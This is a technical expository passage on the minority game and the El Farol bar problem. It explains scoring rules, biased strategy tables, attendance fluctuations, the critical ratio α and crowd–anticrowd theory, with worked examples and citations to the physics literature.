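Yeung and Zhang (2008), in *Minority Games*, write these rules as formulas, using choices of +1 and −1 instead of 1 and 0. Let h(t) be the history in round t, and let a_i,s(h) be the choice that player i's table number s gives after history h. U_i,s(t) is the score of that table. The player uses the table with the highest score:

s_i(t) = the value of s for which U_i,s(t) is largest

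The player's choice, a_i(t), is the entry for h(t) in that table. The net attendance is the sum of all the choices:

A(t) = a_1(t) + a_2(t) + … + a_N(t)

Every table's score then changes by one point:

U_i,s(t + 1) = U_i,s(t) − sign[a_i,s(h(t)) × A(t)]

Here "sign" means +1 for a positive number and −1 for a negative number. If A is −21, side +1 was the minority. For a table that gave +1, the product is −21 and its sign is −1, so subtracting it raises the table's score by one, while a table that gave −1 loses a point.

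Challet and Zhang originally gave a table no points for a wrong prediction, rather than subtracting one. Both rules rank the tables in the same order, because a table with p points after t rounds under the original rule has 2p − t under the rule that subtracts.

The score can also change by an amount that depends on the size of A. In *Statistical mechanics of socio-economic systems with heterogeneous agents*, De Martino and Marsili subtract a_i,s(h(t)) × A(t)/N from each table's score every round. This matches the linear payoff, so a table gains more for being right in a lopsided round. This rule can therefore rank tables differently from a simple count of correct rounds.

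### Three players and four rounds

A very small game shows how the rules fit together. Suppose there are three players (N = 3) with a memory of one round (M = 1) and two tables each (S = 2). The history is then just the last winner, and only four tables exist:

| Table | Choice after 0 | Choice after 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Copy | 0 | 1 |
| Opposite | 1 | 0 |
| Always 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always 1 | 1 | 1 |

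Player 1 holds "copy" and "opposite", player 2 holds "always 0" and "copy", and player 3 holds "always 1" and "opposite". The starting history is 0, and each player begins with the first table listed. Players whose tables are tied stay with the one they are using, which keeps coin tosses out of the example.

| Round | History | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 | Winning side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
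| 1 | 0 | copy: 0 | always 0: 0 | always 1: 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | opposite: 0 | always 0: 0 | always 1: 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | opposite: 0 | copy: 1 | always 1: 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | opposite: 1 | copy: 0 | always 1: 1 | 0 |

The virtual points after each round are:

| After round | Copy | Opposite | Always 0 | Always 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

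In round 1, players 1 and 2 choose side 0 and player 3 wins alone on side 1. The "opposite" and "always 1" tables give side 1 after the history 0, so each gets a point. Player 1 switches from "copy" to "opposite", which now has a higher score. Player 2's tables are tied at zero and player 3's are tied at one, so neither player switches.

The history is now 1. Player 1's new table gives side 0, player 2 stays on side 0, and player 3 wins again. This time "copy" and "always 1" each gain a point. Player 1's tables are tied, but player 2 now has a point for "copy" and none for "always 0", so player 2 switches to "copy".

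In round 3, the history is still 1, so "copy" sends player 2 to side 1 with player 3. Player 1 wins alone on side 0. "Opposite" and "always 0" each get a point, and no player has a reason to switch. The history is now 0, so player 1 moves to side 1 and player 2 moves to side 0. Player 2 wins round 4, and "copy" and "always 0" each get a point.

After four rounds, every table has two points. Player 3 has two real points, and players 1 and 2 have one each.

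The scores are equal because each history occurred twice and was followed by a different winner each time. After history 0, side 1 won in round 1 and side 0 won in round 4. After history 1, side 1 won in round 2 and side 0 won in round 3. A table always names the same side after the same history, so it is right once and wrong once for each history. For any M, if every history occurs once with each winner, which takes 2^(M+1) rounds, every table is right in exactly half of those rounds.

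Larger games can behave similarly. In *Phenomenology of minority games in efficient regime*, Wawrzyniak and Wislicki (2009) simulated 401 players with M = 1 and 1,601 players with M = 2, and found that net attendance tended to repeat after 2^(M+1) rounds.

The example also shows a flaw in the virtual points. In round 1, player 1's "opposite" table gets a point because its entry is side 1, but player 1 would not have won by using it. Player 1 would have joined player 3 on side 1, making it the larger side, and player 2 would have won. Player 1 still switches to "opposite" because of that point.

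The same thing happens in all four rounds because each ends in the closest possible split, where a loser who had switched alone would still have lost. After a wider split, that loser would have won, so the virtual point is deserved. De Martino and Marsili point out that players who are told only which side won cannot tell these cases apart. The error is less frequent in a large group, where the closest split is only one of many possible results, but a later section explains why it still does a lot of damage.

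### What chance decides

Only three things in the game are random: the tables each player is dealt, the starting history and the coin tosses that break ties. The example specified the tables and the history and needed no coin tosses, so the rules determined all four rounds.

The deal has the most lasting effect because the players never get new tables. The example had 4⁶ = 4,096 possible deals, and a different one could have produced different winners. Physicists call randomness that is set once and then stays fixed "quenched disorder". Two runs with the same N, M and S can therefore give different results, so researchers usually average over many deals.

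The starting history matters much less. Hart and Johnson assume that its effects disappear with time, and they typically run a game for more than 10,000 rounds. They start every table's score at zero, because giving some tables a large enough lead may bias the game permanently. Chakraborti and colleagues find that starting scores affect the long-run results only when there are many players for each history.

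Ties need more attention because a whole group of players can be tied at once. In *Deterministic Dynamics in the Minority Game*, Jefferies, Hart and Johnson counted how often the coin tosses changed the winning side and found a small effect that was still too large to ignore. It was smaller when scores depended on the size of A, since two tables are then less likely to have exactly the same score. They also studied a version with no randomness after the start, in which exactly half of the players tied between the same two tables use each one.

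Once the program has dealt the tables, the current history and scores determine the next round, apart from the coin tosses. Wawrzyniak and Wislicki use this to describe the game as a series of moves between states. When there are so many players that many of them hold each table, they do not need to know who holds which. With M = 1 and one-point scoring, they find the game has only 12 possible states, however many people play.

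After round 4 of the three-player game, the history is 0 again and all the tables are tied, as at the start. If the players broke ties with coin tosses, only the tosses could make the next four rounds different from the first four. In the version without coin tosses, players 1 and 2 are now using their second tables, so the game continues differently. Side 0 wins round 5 and side 1 wins round 6. In round 7 all three players choose side 1 and nobody wins. The empty side 0 still counts as the smaller one, so it goes into the history as the winner, and "opposite" and "always 0" each get another virtual point.

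## How far the minority game is still the bar problem

In their first paper on the game, Challet and Zhang remarked that Arthur's 60% rule raises no new questions and that the results look similar. They gave no figures to support this, and the two models differ in more than the attendance threshold.

| | Arthur's bar problem | Minority game |
|---|---|---|
| Good places | 60 for 100 people | 50 for 101 players |
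| Staying home on a crowded night | worth the same as any night at home | wins a point |
| Public record | attendance in every past week | winning side in the last M rounds |
| What each person holds | 6, 12 or 23 predictors, written by Arthur | a few lookup tables, drawn at random |
| What a rule produces | a number, which the person compares with 60 | a choice |
| How a rule scores | by the size of its misses, with recent weeks counting most | one point for each right choice, with all rounds counting equally |

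### From forecasts to choices

Arthur's program scores a forecast by how close it was to the actual attendance, even if it led to the wrong choice. When 59 people come to the bar, the program scores a forecast of 61 above one of 5, although only the forecast of 5 leads its owner to go and have a good evening. Challet, Marsili and Ottino argue in *Shedding light on El Farol* that the forecast of 5 is better, because a predictor should earn points for the payoff it brings. They attribute scoring by payoff to Arthur, but the code that Zambrano obtained does not use it.

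If only the decision counts, two predictors whose forecasts always fall on the same side of 60 are interchangeable. Suppose people remember only last week's attendance. A predictor then has to give a forecast for each of the 101 possible values, from 0 to 100, and there are about 10²⁰² such predictors. But people use each forecast only to decide whether to go or stay, so the predictors reduce to 2¹⁰¹ lookup tables, or about 2.5 × 10³⁰.

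Some tables come from far more predictors than others. The 60 forecasts from 0 to 59 mean "go", and the 41 from 60 to 100 mean "stay", so a table with "go" in K of its 101 rows comes from 60^K × 41^(101−K) predictors. (The formula in the paper has the two exponents swapped, but its conclusion is correct.) A random predictor gives "go" in any given row with probability 60/101, or L/(N + 1) for a bar with L places and N people. If people remember two weeks, a table has 10,201 rows, and almost every random predictor gives "go" in between 58% and 61% of them.

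One hundred people with random predictors will produce an average attendance of about 59, even if they never keep score of their predictors and choose among them at random. Challet, Marsili and Ottino conclude that Arthur's main result is trivial and requires no intelligence.

An average attendance of 60 is also a poor measure of how well people use the bar. If 20 people came one week and 100 the next, the average would be 60, but the bar would be two-thirds empty the first week and badly overcrowded the second. The harder question is how far attendance strays from 60 in a typical week.

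### Consistent tables

Random predictors have the right average, but they are strange rules for a person to follow. One of them might forecast 12 after an attendance of 34 and 90 after 35. To avoid such jumps, Challet, Marsili and Ottino let people's choices depend only on whether each of the last M weeks was crowded, which gives the lookup tables of the minority game.

They also need the tables to be consistent, which means that, on average, the share of "go" entries matches the share of people there is room for. With 60 places for 100 people, 60% of the entries should be "go". Likewise, if a predictor is a weighted sum of past attendances, its weights should add up to 1, or its forecasts will be too high or too low even when attendance is steady. A general definition is harder to give because the average has to be taken over the histories that come up in the game, and these depend on the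 tables.

The bias, γ, measures how far a set of tables is from being consistent. If ā is the probability that an entry says "go", and ℓ = L/N is the share of people the bar can hold, then

γ = (ā − ℓ) × √(2^M) / √(ℓ(1 − ℓ))

Tables drawn at random differ in how often they output "go", and γ compares the bias with this variation. When γ is 1, the average table outputs "go" too often by about one standard deviation.

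When γ is zero in the bar problem, the equations for the size of the swings are the same as in the minority game, so physicists can apply what they know about one model to the other. γ is also zero in the minority game, because half the players can win and the table entries are split evenly between the two sides on average. In the bar problem, the capacity is 60% of the players and an average of 60% of the table entries are "go", so attendance has the same random variation around the capacity.

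Challet calls the two models "rigorously equivalent" on these grounds, and says that Arthur's predictors were consistent. Their consistency is hard to check because Arthur never listed them all. The proof also applies to a bar problem with one-bit records and payoff scoring, which Arthur's program did not have.

### When the tables are biased

When each person has two tables, average attendance never matches the capacity if γ is above 1/√π (about 0.564) or below −1/√π. If someone draws two tables at random, the one with more "go" entries will be, on average, 0.564 standard deviations above the mean. When the tables have too few "go" entries by more than that, the bar stays too empty even if everyone always uses the table that sends them there more often. Adding people and places in the same proportion doesn't help, because the new people have the same kind of tables.

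For example, suppose 100 people share 60 places but use the minority game's strategy tables, which are filled in by fair coin flips, so about half the entries are "go". The last column of this table gives the average attendance if everyone always uses whichever of their two strategy tables has more "go" entries, assuming all histories are equally common.

| Memory M | Size of γ | Highest average attendance |
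|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.29 | 68.8 |
| 2 | 0.41 | 63.7 |
| 3 | 0.58 | 59.8 |
| 4 | 0.82 | 57.0 |
| 6 | 1.63 | 53.5 |

With a memory of two weeks, people can still make up for the bias in their tables, and the theory predicts an average attendance of 60. With a memory of three weeks or more they can't, because longer tables are all close to half "go" and half "stay", so having two to choose from helps less.

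In the real game, histories are not equally common, and this can help. If the bar is usually too empty, a run of uncrowded weeks becomes the most common history. If that history came up every week, about 25 of the 100 people would have to go, 25 would have to stay home, and the other 50 could choose, as in the minority game. Attendance could then settle anywhere from 25 to 75, including 60. By this argument, any group of 80 to 240 people with fair-coin tables could learn to fill 60 places. The simulations in *Shedding light on El Farol* depart from the theory when the bias is large because histories are not equally common.

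Consistent tables do not always give the best result either. With a short memory, the swings in attendance are largest when the tables are exactly consistent, and a small bias in either direction reduces the swings.

### Does the 60% rule raise new questions?

Johnson and colleagues tested other capacities with 101 players who had two fair-coin tables each and learned only whether the bar had been crowded. They ran 32 games of 10,000 rounds for each memory length. With 48 places, the results resembled those of the minority game, and the swings were smallest at a memory of about five. With 40 places, the swings were smallest at a memory of about three.

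With 30 places, the games split into two groups. In one group attendance swung about as much as in the minority game, and in the other it hardly moved, with a standard deviation below 1. The games in the second group got stuck. After a long run of crowded weeks, about a quarter of the players have "go" in both their tables. If there are more than 30 of these players, they overfill the bar, so the next week's history is the same and they go again. They lose every week because neither table would keep them at home. The number of such players averages 25 and exceeds 30 in roughly one deal in nine. The games don't get stuck if the players read random histories instead of the real one.

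A bar with 70 places is the mirror image of one with 30, except that the trapped players are the ones who stay home. Arthur's 60% rule is closest to the mirror image of a bar with 40 places, where the two groups had only begun to separate.

Challet and Zhang's remark therefore holds for consistent tables but not for the fair-coin tables they used. Challet later acknowledged the distinction, writing that anyone who uses fair-coin tables with a capacity other than half is mostly studying the side effects of inconsistency.

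The 60% rule also raises a question that the minority game cannot ask, which is whether average attendance matches the capacity at all. In the minority game, the symmetry between the two sides settles this in advance. In versions of the bar problem with real attendance figures, the average often misses:

- Johnson, Jarvis and colleagues, in *Volatility and Agent Adaptability in a Self-Organizing Market*, gave people five predictors each from a varied pool. Average attendance was slightly below the 60 places when fewer than 120 people played, and above it when more did.
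- Luş, Aydın and colleagues, in *El Farol Revisited*, used 76 predictors and had people switch to a random one after each wrong decision. The average matched the capacity only when the bar held exactly half the people. It was too low for larger bars and too high for smaller ones.

In both cases average attendance shifts from the capacity towards half the population. *Algorithm stickiness and the memory extent delimit the rationality of El Farol attendees* cites a proof that average attendance always lies between these two values. The average of 59.07 in Zambrano's run of Arthur's code fits this. Luş and colleagues suggest that attendance converges to a "perceived" capacity, but they infer this capacity from the attendance itself, so it doesn't explain why attendance differs from the actual capacity.

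### What better forecasting does

Fogel and colleagues, whose bar-goers bred new forecasting formulas every week, found an average attendance of 56.3, which also lies between 50 and 60. They counted how often each attendance figure followed each of the others, and used these frequencies to calculate the long-run distribution of attendance. In 300 new trials, the distribution of final-week attendance matched the calculation. A process with a fixed long-run distribution has a stable long-run average, so attendance did settle in that sense, although not at 60. Fogel and colleagues concluded that attendance does not tend towards any equilibrium, but their analysis suggests something weaker.

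It is also unclear whether breeding caused the shortfall. The formulas began with random weights between −1 and 1 that were not required to add up to 1, so the predictors were not necessarily consistent. Running the same formulas without breeding would have separated the two effects, but Fogel and colleagues did not do this.

Cohen and Restrepo (2023), in *The Impact of Meta-Strategy on Attendance Dynamics in the El Farol Bar Problem*, studied similar formulas without breeding. They compared two ways of choosing among predictors based on the last M weeks. One counts how often each predictor led to the right decision, as in the minority game. The other adds up the squares of each predictor's errors, which is closer to Arthur's method.

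Attendance can get stuck above the capacity when people score their predictors by counting right decisions and have few predictors and a short memory. Suppose that a bar is pleasant with fewer than 600 people, and that 700 of 1,000 people come every week. Each person has two predictors and remembers two weeks. With steady attendance, a predictor forecasts 700 times the sum of its weights. Staying home is the right decision, so anyone with a predictor that forecasts 600 or more uses it and stays home. If the weights are drawn evenly between −1 and 1, a predictor forecasts fewer than 600 with probability 0.837, and both of a person's predictors do so with probability 0.837², or 0.70. So 700 people keep coming every week. Johnson and colleagues found the same effect with lookup tables. With more predictors or a longer memory, attendance moves around the capacity instead, often with very large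 swings.

When people minimise their misses, attendance can settle above or below the capacity. For two predictors and two weeks of memory, Cohen and Restrepo's equation gives steady attendances of about 548, 711 and 831 for capacities of 300, 600 and 900.

The two methods differ most when people have many predictors. Counting right decisions gives smaller swings in attendance as the number of predictors and the memory grow. Minimising misses gives larger swings if the number of predictors grows but the memory does not, and in some runs attendance alternates between nobody and everybody. With enough predictors, everyone finds nearly the same best one and makes the same choice. Better individual forecasts then lead to a worse result for the group, which may also be why attendance swung so widely in Fogel's experiment. Johnson, Jarvis and colleagues had found a similar effect in 1998, with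 the smallest swings when each person had about four predictors from a pool of 45.

Cohen and Restrepo then tried a different kind of evolution. People whose recent decisions were right less than 70% of the time sometimes drew a new memory length and a new set of predictors. This brought attendance closer to the capacity under both methods. The new predictors were no more accurate than the old ones, and Cohen and Restrepo attribute the improvement to the greater variety among people.

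### Is Arthur's result trivial?

The argument that average attendance automatically matches the bar's capacity applies to predictors drawn evenly from all possible ones. Arthur wrote a few dozen by hand and expected the bar-goers' learning to correct any imbalance among them. The fair-coin example partly supports this. People who used those tables without learning would fill only 50 of the 60 places on average, but according to the theory, learners with a two-week memory would fill all 60. Learning can correct a moderate bias, but not an arbitrarily large one.

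Random choice also does not explain the rest of Arthur's simulation, because attendance in Zambrano's run varied more than twice as much as it would have if the bar-goers had chosen independently. They were reacting to the same past figures, and their reactions did not cancel out.

Zambrano offers a better explanation of the average. He proved that if people learn as Arthur's agents do, the long-run distribution of attendance approaches that of a Nash equilibrium, which has a median of 60. The proof lets people choose any forecast from 0 to 100, while Arthur's agents had at most 23 predictors. But Zambrano reports that these were varied enough that every agent always had one forecast below 60 and another of 60 or more, so nobody was forced to go or to stay home, unlike the trapped people in the other models. This probably explains why Arthur's average came out so close to 60 and Cohen and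 Restrepo's did not.

Arthur's statement that average attendance always converges to 60, whatever types of predictor he used, is still too strong. He later added the condition that the forecasts be reasonably diverse, but Luş and colleagues used 76 diverse predictors and average attendance did not match the capacity.

In a later review, Chakraborti, Challet, Marsili, Zhang and colleagues call the average of 60 a "fortunate and generic by-product" of unbiased predictors. They still hold that Arthur's broader point "remains fully valid", because people with imperfect rules can reach an acceptable outcome, but only if their rules differ. That argument does not depend on the average being exactly 60.

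In his foreword to the physicists' book, Arthur accepted that they had changed the subject from ill-defined problems to how efficiently the players share the places.

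## Fluctuations: when learners do better or worse than coin tossing

Over many rounds of the minority game, each side attracts about half the players on average, but groups differ in how far a typical round strays from an even split. A 1–100 split produces one winner when there could have been 50, and Challet and Zhang called such a round "a huge waste".

The fluctuation, σ², measures this waste. It is the average of A² over many rounds, where A is the net attendance. Under the linear payoff, the group loses σ² per round on average. Under the one-point rule, the number of winners depends on |A|, not A². If A follows a bell curve, |A| averages about 0.8σ, so a smaller σ still means more winners.

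Many papers count the players on one side instead of using A, the difference between the two sides. Moving one player to the other side changes the count by 1 and A by 2, so σ is half as large for the count and σ² is a quarter as large.

If every player tosses a coin, σ² = N. Each player's choice is +1 or −1, so its square is always 1, and the N squares add up to N. The other terms in A² are products of two different players' choices, and these average zero because the tosses are independent. With 101 players, σ is about 10, and the number of players on each side has a standard deviation of about 5. Researchers usually report σ²/N, so the coin-toss benchmark is 1.

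Learning can change σ² by changing how often players agree. The variance σ² is N plus the average product of two players' choices, summed over all ordered pairs, so it is above N if pairs agree more than half the time on average and below N if they agree less. *Modeling Market Mechanism with Minority Game* uses this relation to connect σ² with the distance between players' tables, since two players with very different tables seldom make the same choice. In a large group, small changes in agreement change σ² a lot. If 101 players always split 51 to 50, pairs would agree 49.5% of the time instead of 50%. If they agreed 55% of the time, σ² would be 11 times its coin-tossing value.

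### Does a longer memory help?

In their first simulations, Challet and Zhang gave 1,001 players memories of 6, 8 and 10 rounds. In every run, the number of players on one side fluctuated around half the group, and the fluctuations were smaller when the players had longer memories. Challet and Zhang found it remarkable that selfish players could share the places better just by using a longer record of past rounds.

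Challet and Zhang also put players with different memories, from 1 to 10 rounds, into one group of 1,001 and gave each player five tables. Players with longer memories won more often on average, and their success varied less among players with the same memory. The advantage levelled off at a memory of about 6 rounds. Challet and Zhang thought the record of winning sides was too crude for more analysis to help.

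This run measures the advantage of remembering more than other players, not whether a group does better when everyone's memory grows. Challet and Zhang let memory evolve in a variant where copies of the best player replaced the worst. All players began with M = 2, and a copy's memory could be one round longer or shorter than the original's. The average memory rose and then levelled off, at a higher value for 1,001 players than for 101. The level also depended on how often players were replaced.

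Savit, Manuca and Riolo, in *Adaptive Competition, Market Efficiency, Phase Transitions and Spin-Glasses*, tested the group's performance over a wider range of memories. They simulated 101 players with two tables each, and for every M they ran 32 games of 10,000 rounds with different deals of the tables. The results fall into three parts:

- With a short memory, σ was far above the coin-toss benchmark, and it varied widely from one deal to another.
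- At M = 6, σ was at its lowest and clearly below the benchmark.
- With a longer memory, σ rose slowly back towards the benchmark.

A longer memory helps the group only up to a point, and players with a short memory would do better to toss coins.

Learning causes this pattern, since it disappears when players have nothing to choose between. In *The Structure of Adaptive Competition in Minority Games*, Manuca, Li and colleagues ran the same game with one table per player, so the players could not adapt and the winning sides eventually repeated in a fixed cycle. The values of σ were scattered around the coin-tossing benchmark, with a slight bias towards smaller values, and the huge swings at short memories did not appear.

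### One curve for groups of every size

Savit and colleagues repeated the simulations with other numbers of players. The best memory length grew with the logarithm of N. When they plotted σ²/N against 2^M/N, the ratio of possible histories to players, the results for all group sizes fell on nearly the same curve. This ratio is now called α. Doubling the number of players therefore has about the same effect on σ²/N as shortening everyone's memory by one round.

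α matters because the players have to deal with every history using the same few tables. After a given history, some players' tables leave them no choice, and these committed players are rarely divided evenly. The others can make up for the imbalance, but each of them can only decide how often to use one table or the other, and that decision affects many histories at once. Chakraborti and colleagues compare this to solving equations. There are 2^M imbalances to cancel and only N players who can adjust, so the ratio of the two determines whether they can succeed.

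Savit and colleagues put the lowest point of the curve near α = 0.5, but because M is a whole number, they could test only values of α a factor of two apart for each group size. Manuca and colleagues filled in the gaps by merging some pairs of histories that differ only in their oldest round. A table with 11 rows, for example, has a memory of log₂ 11, or about 3.46. With 101 players, σ was lowest for memories between about 5.2 and 5.7. Using results for several group sizes, they put the minimum near α = 0.35.

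In *Statistical mechanics of systems with heterogeneous agents*, Challet, Marsili and Zecchina calculated a critical α of 0.3374 for a very large group of players with two tables each, the linear payoff and randomly drawn histories. This value corresponds to 34 histories for 101 players, or a memory of just over 5, and to 338 histories for 1,001 players, or a memory of about 8.4. Chakraborti and colleagues report that the minimum in simulations is near α = 0.4, and that it gets lower and moves to smaller α as the group grows.

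By analogy with the phases of matter, physicists say the game has two phases, a crowded phase when α is below the critical value and an uncrowded phase when α is above it. These are also called the symmetric and asymmetric phases, because the history helps to forecast the winner to different degrees in each. Learners can beat coin tossing even in the crowded phase. With 101 players and M = 5, for example, α is 0.317, below the critical value, and σ is below the benchmark.

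In a finite group, the change from one phase to the other may also be gradual. Manuca and colleagues suggested this after finding that, at memories between about 4.8 and 5.5, some deals produced the large, variable swings typical of short memories, while others produced the small swings typical of longer ones.

The two phases also respond differently when more players join and the memory stays the same. Savit and colleagues found that σ grew in proportion to N with M = 3 and in proportion to √N with M = 16. Doubling the group therefore doubles the swings in the crowded phase but multiplies them by only about 1.4 in the uncrowded phase. As a group grows, the share of places it wastes shrinks towards zero if the players toss coins, but stays the same if they are learners with a short memory.

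### How learners end up on the same side

Savit and colleagues explain the large swings by following one history through the game. Suppose the history 01 comes up for the first time in a game with many players, each with two tables.

1. Nobody has learned anything about this history, so the players split roughly evenly, as coin-tossers would. Say side 1 wins.
2. Every table that gives side 1 after 01 gains a virtual point.
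3. The next time 01 comes up, players who hold such a table use it. A quarter of the players have side 0 in both their tables for this history and must choose it. The other 75% have side 1 in at least one table, so they choose side 1 and lose.
4. Every table that gives side 0 after 01 now gains a point. All the tables have gained one point from this history, so it no longer favors either side, and the players split roughly evenly when it next comes up.

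The cycle then starts again. The first, third and fifth appearances of a history produce fairly even splits, and the second, fourth and sixth produce lopsided ones. Manuca and colleagues saw this in a game with 101 players and M = 2, in which bursts of very uneven rounds alternated with calmer ones.

Any one player would have gained by choosing side 1 if the others had continued to split evenly, but all the players learn this from the earlier round at the same time.

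In the crowded phase, players therefore do better by not reacting. Manuca and colleagues found that players whose two tables were most alike won the most there, because they had the least opportunity to switch. How much their tables resembled other players' tables made no difference. Challet and Zhang had also noticed that players who switched tables more often tended to win less.

### Why the crowd is usually smaller than 75%

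The 75% figure assumes that the point from the last appearance of 01 decides which table each player uses. But tables also gain points after other histories, so a player whose "side 1" table gained a point after 01 may have another table with more points.

When M = 1, the only histories are 0 and 1. In the two-step cycle, each history has come up an odd number of times about half the time, and only then does it leave one group of tables a point ahead. A player's two tables disagree about the other history half the time. The other history therefore affects the difference between their scores with probability 1/4, and it is equally likely to favor either table. With probability 1/8, it cancels the point from the current history and the player tosses a coin. This lowers the share choosing the last winner from 75% to 72%.

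With a longer memory, there are many more histories that can leave points behind. Manuca and colleagues assume that these leftover points are independent of each other. On that assumption, the share of players who choose the side that won last time, when a history comes up for the second time, is as follows:

| Memory M | Other histories | Share choosing the last winner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 72% |
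| 2 | 3 | 68% |
| 3 | 7 | 63% |
| 4 | 15 | 60% |
| 5 | 31 | 57% |

The difference between a player's two scores behaves like a random walk with one possible step for each other history, so its typical size grows as √(2^M). A single point from the current history changes the player's choice only if the scores are otherwise almost level, and this becomes less likely in proportion to 1/√(2^M). The share choosing the last winner is therefore about

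1/2 + 0.4/√(2^M)

This means that A is about 0.8N/√(2^M) in the lopsided rounds, and A² is about 0.64N²/2^M. These are only half the rounds, so they contribute 0.32N²/2^M to σ². The ordinary random variation in how players divide adds about N. Dividing by N, and remembering that α = 2^M/N, gives

σ²/N ≈ 1 + 0.32/α

This explains the left side of the curve, where α is small. The 1 is then negligible and σ²/N is proportional to 1/α, as Savit and colleagues found in their simulations. When M is fixed, this makes σ² proportional to N², so σ is proportional to N.

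Manuca and colleagues' own formula, in headcounts, is

σ² ≈ N/4 + N²χ²/(3 × 2^M)

where χ depends on the number of tables and is 0.564 for two. In units of A this becomes σ²/N ≈ 1 + 0.42/α, which has the same form but a larger coefficient. The difference comes from a slip in their bell curve for the scores. The probabilities they assume give a variance of 1/2 for each history, but the curve has a variance of 3/8. Correcting it changes the 3 in their formula to a 4 and the coefficient to 0.32.

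They also estimate where the cycle breaks down. The number of extra players on the last winning side is roughly N/√(2^M), while random variation in the split is roughly √N. These are about equal when α is around 1, and the last winning side then no longer reliably attracts a majority. In the simulations, the cycle weakens before that. With 101 players and a short memory, the second appearance of a history almost always had the opposite winner to the first, but at M = 5 this happened only about 70% of the time.

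The cycle can explain why learners do worse than coin-tossers, but not why they sometimes do better, because the formula always gives a value above 1.

### Crowds and anticrowds

Johnson, Hart and Hui, in *Crowd effects and volatility in a competitive market*, explained both parts of the curve by counting how many players use each table. Players who use the same table form a crowd, and those who use its opposite form an anticrowd. If 60 players use one table and 41 use its opposite, the choices of 41 players in each group cancel out, and the remaining 19 players determine A.

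Hart and Johnson later derived the account in full. It uses the reduced set, whose tables form 2^M pairs of opposites. If all histories are equally common, the contributions of different pairs to σ² simply add up:

σ² = the sum over all pairs of (crowd − anticrowd)²

If all 101 players used the same table, σ² would be 101², or 10,201. If everyone used a different table and no two tables were opposites, there would be 101 crowds of one, and σ² would be 101, the same as for coin tossing. If every crowd faced an anticrowd of the same size, σ² would be zero.

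The sizes depend on how the tables rank. A player uses the best table they hold, so only players who drew the best table use it, only players who drew the second-best but not the best use that one, and so on. The opposite of the best table is always the worst, because it is wrong whenever the best one is right. With 101 players, M = 2 and two tables each, there are eight tables in the reduced set, and the expected numbers of users are:

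| Pair of opposite tables | Users of the higher-ranked table | Users of its opposite | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st and 8th | 23.7 | 1.6 | 22.1 |
| 2nd and 7th | 20.5 | 4.7 | 15.8 |
| 3rd and 6th | 17.4 | 7.9 | 9.5 |
| 4th and 5th | 14.2 | 11.0 | 3.2 |

The squares of the differences add up to about 837, or 8.3 times the coin-toss benchmark. Players hardly ever use the worst table, because they must have drawn it twice to do so, so nothing cancels out the crowd on the best one.

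As the memory grows, so does the number of tables, and more players have only two poor ones and join the anticrowds. In *Crowd-anticrowd theory of the Minority Game*, Hart, Jefferies and colleagues simulated 101 players and recorded the popularity of the table opposite the most popular one. At M = 2 the opposite table was the least popular, but at M = 5 it was one of the most popular, so the largest crowd faced an anticrowd of similar size. This is why the swings are so small near the critical value. At M = 10, a table's popularity had little connection to that of its opposite. Hardly any two players then use the same table or opposite ones, so they behave almost as if they were independent.

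For short memories, this approach agrees well with the two-step cycle. If the opposite of the most popular table is always the least popular, and so on down the list, the formula of Hart and colleagues gives σ²/N ≈ 1/(3α), or 0.33/α, almost the same as the 0.32/α from following a single history. If the popularity of a table has nothing to do with that of its opposite, σ² is half as large. Results for individual deals tended to lie between these two values. For long memories with two tables, their formula gives

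σ²/N ≈ 1 − (2N − 1)/2^(M+1)

which approaches 1 from below. With 101 players and M = 10, σ² is still about 10% under the benchmark.

Hart and colleagues counted the users of each table in simulations and put those counts into the sum over pairs. The result matched the simulated σ for every memory they tried and for two, three and four tables per player. The sum is almost an exact way of rewriting σ², so it should match if the counts are right. Predicting the counts is a stronger test. Johnson and colleagues did this with a rough guess about how often a table's opposite is in use, and got good agreement over a wide range. For their more accurate curve, Hart and colleagues took the pairing of popular tables with their opposites from simulations. So the account shows what happens at the minimum, but it does not fully explain why crowds and anticrowds become so evenly matched there.

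### Why more tables make things worse

Challet and Zhang attributed the worse results of players with more tables to distraction. But distraction alone cannot explain swings larger than those of coin-tossers, because players who made unrelated mistakes would do no worse than random. Crowds of players making the same choice are a better explanation.

A player with more tables is more likely to have one that predicts the last winning side. If only the current history mattered, the share of players able to follow the last winning side would be 75% with two tables, 87.5% with three and 98% with six. A player with more tables is also less likely to have only bad ones, so the anticrowds shrink. With 101 players, M = 2 and six tables each, about 56 players would use the best table and practically nobody would use its opposite.

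Manuca and colleagues worked out the extreme case, in which every player holds every table. Every second time a history appears, all the players choose the same side and nobody wins. In units of A, σ² is N(N + 1)/2, whatever the memory. For 101 players, that is 51 times the coin-toss benchmark, even though every player has the best possible set of tables.

More tables also reduce the benefit of a longer memory. In simulations with six tables per player, Manuca and colleagues found a similar curve to the one for two tables, but the dip below the benchmark was shallower and occurred at a larger α. With a very large number of tables, the dip disappears, and σ²/N falls as 1/α until it reaches the benchmark and stays there.

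Yeung and Zhang give an approximate rule for the critical value with S tables, 0.3374 + (S − 2)/2, which is 0.84 for three tables and 2.34 for six. Johnson and colleagues found instead that results for different numbers of tables nearly coincide when plotted against 2^(M+1)/(NS), the number of clearly different tables divided by the number of tables the players hold. The two rules disagree for small S, but for large S both put the turning point at a fixed value of this ratio. Under Yeung and Zhang's rule that value is close to 1, so crowding stops when there are about as many clearly different tables as tables the players hold.

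This may explain why Challet and Zhang saw only improvement as the memory grew from 6 to 10. They did not state how many tables each player had in those runs, but they used five in most others. With five tables, the critical value is about 1.84, which for 1,001 players corresponds to a memory of almost 11. All three runs would then be in the crowded phase, where a longer memory always helps. With two tables, the best memory would have been 8 or 9.

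### Is it cooperation?

Challet and Zhang put "cooperation" in their paper's title and wrote that it seemed to arise spontaneously among players who cared only about their own gain. Savit and colleagues preferred "coordination" for the region where learners beat coin tossing, and Manuca and colleagues used both words.

The players in the minority game do not cooperate in the usual game-theoretic sense, because they neither give up anything for a common benefit nor make agreements. A player's interest does not conflict with the group's either. When the split is 40–61, a player who moves alone from the larger side to the smaller one wins a point and makes the split more even. The group does badly when many players make this move together.

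"Coordination" is the better word, since near the critical value the players' choices depend on each other in a way that evens out the split. This coordination is a by-product of their learning. Challet and colleagues showed that players who learn this way minimize how predictable the winning side is, not σ², and that they would waste much less in a Nash equilibrium.

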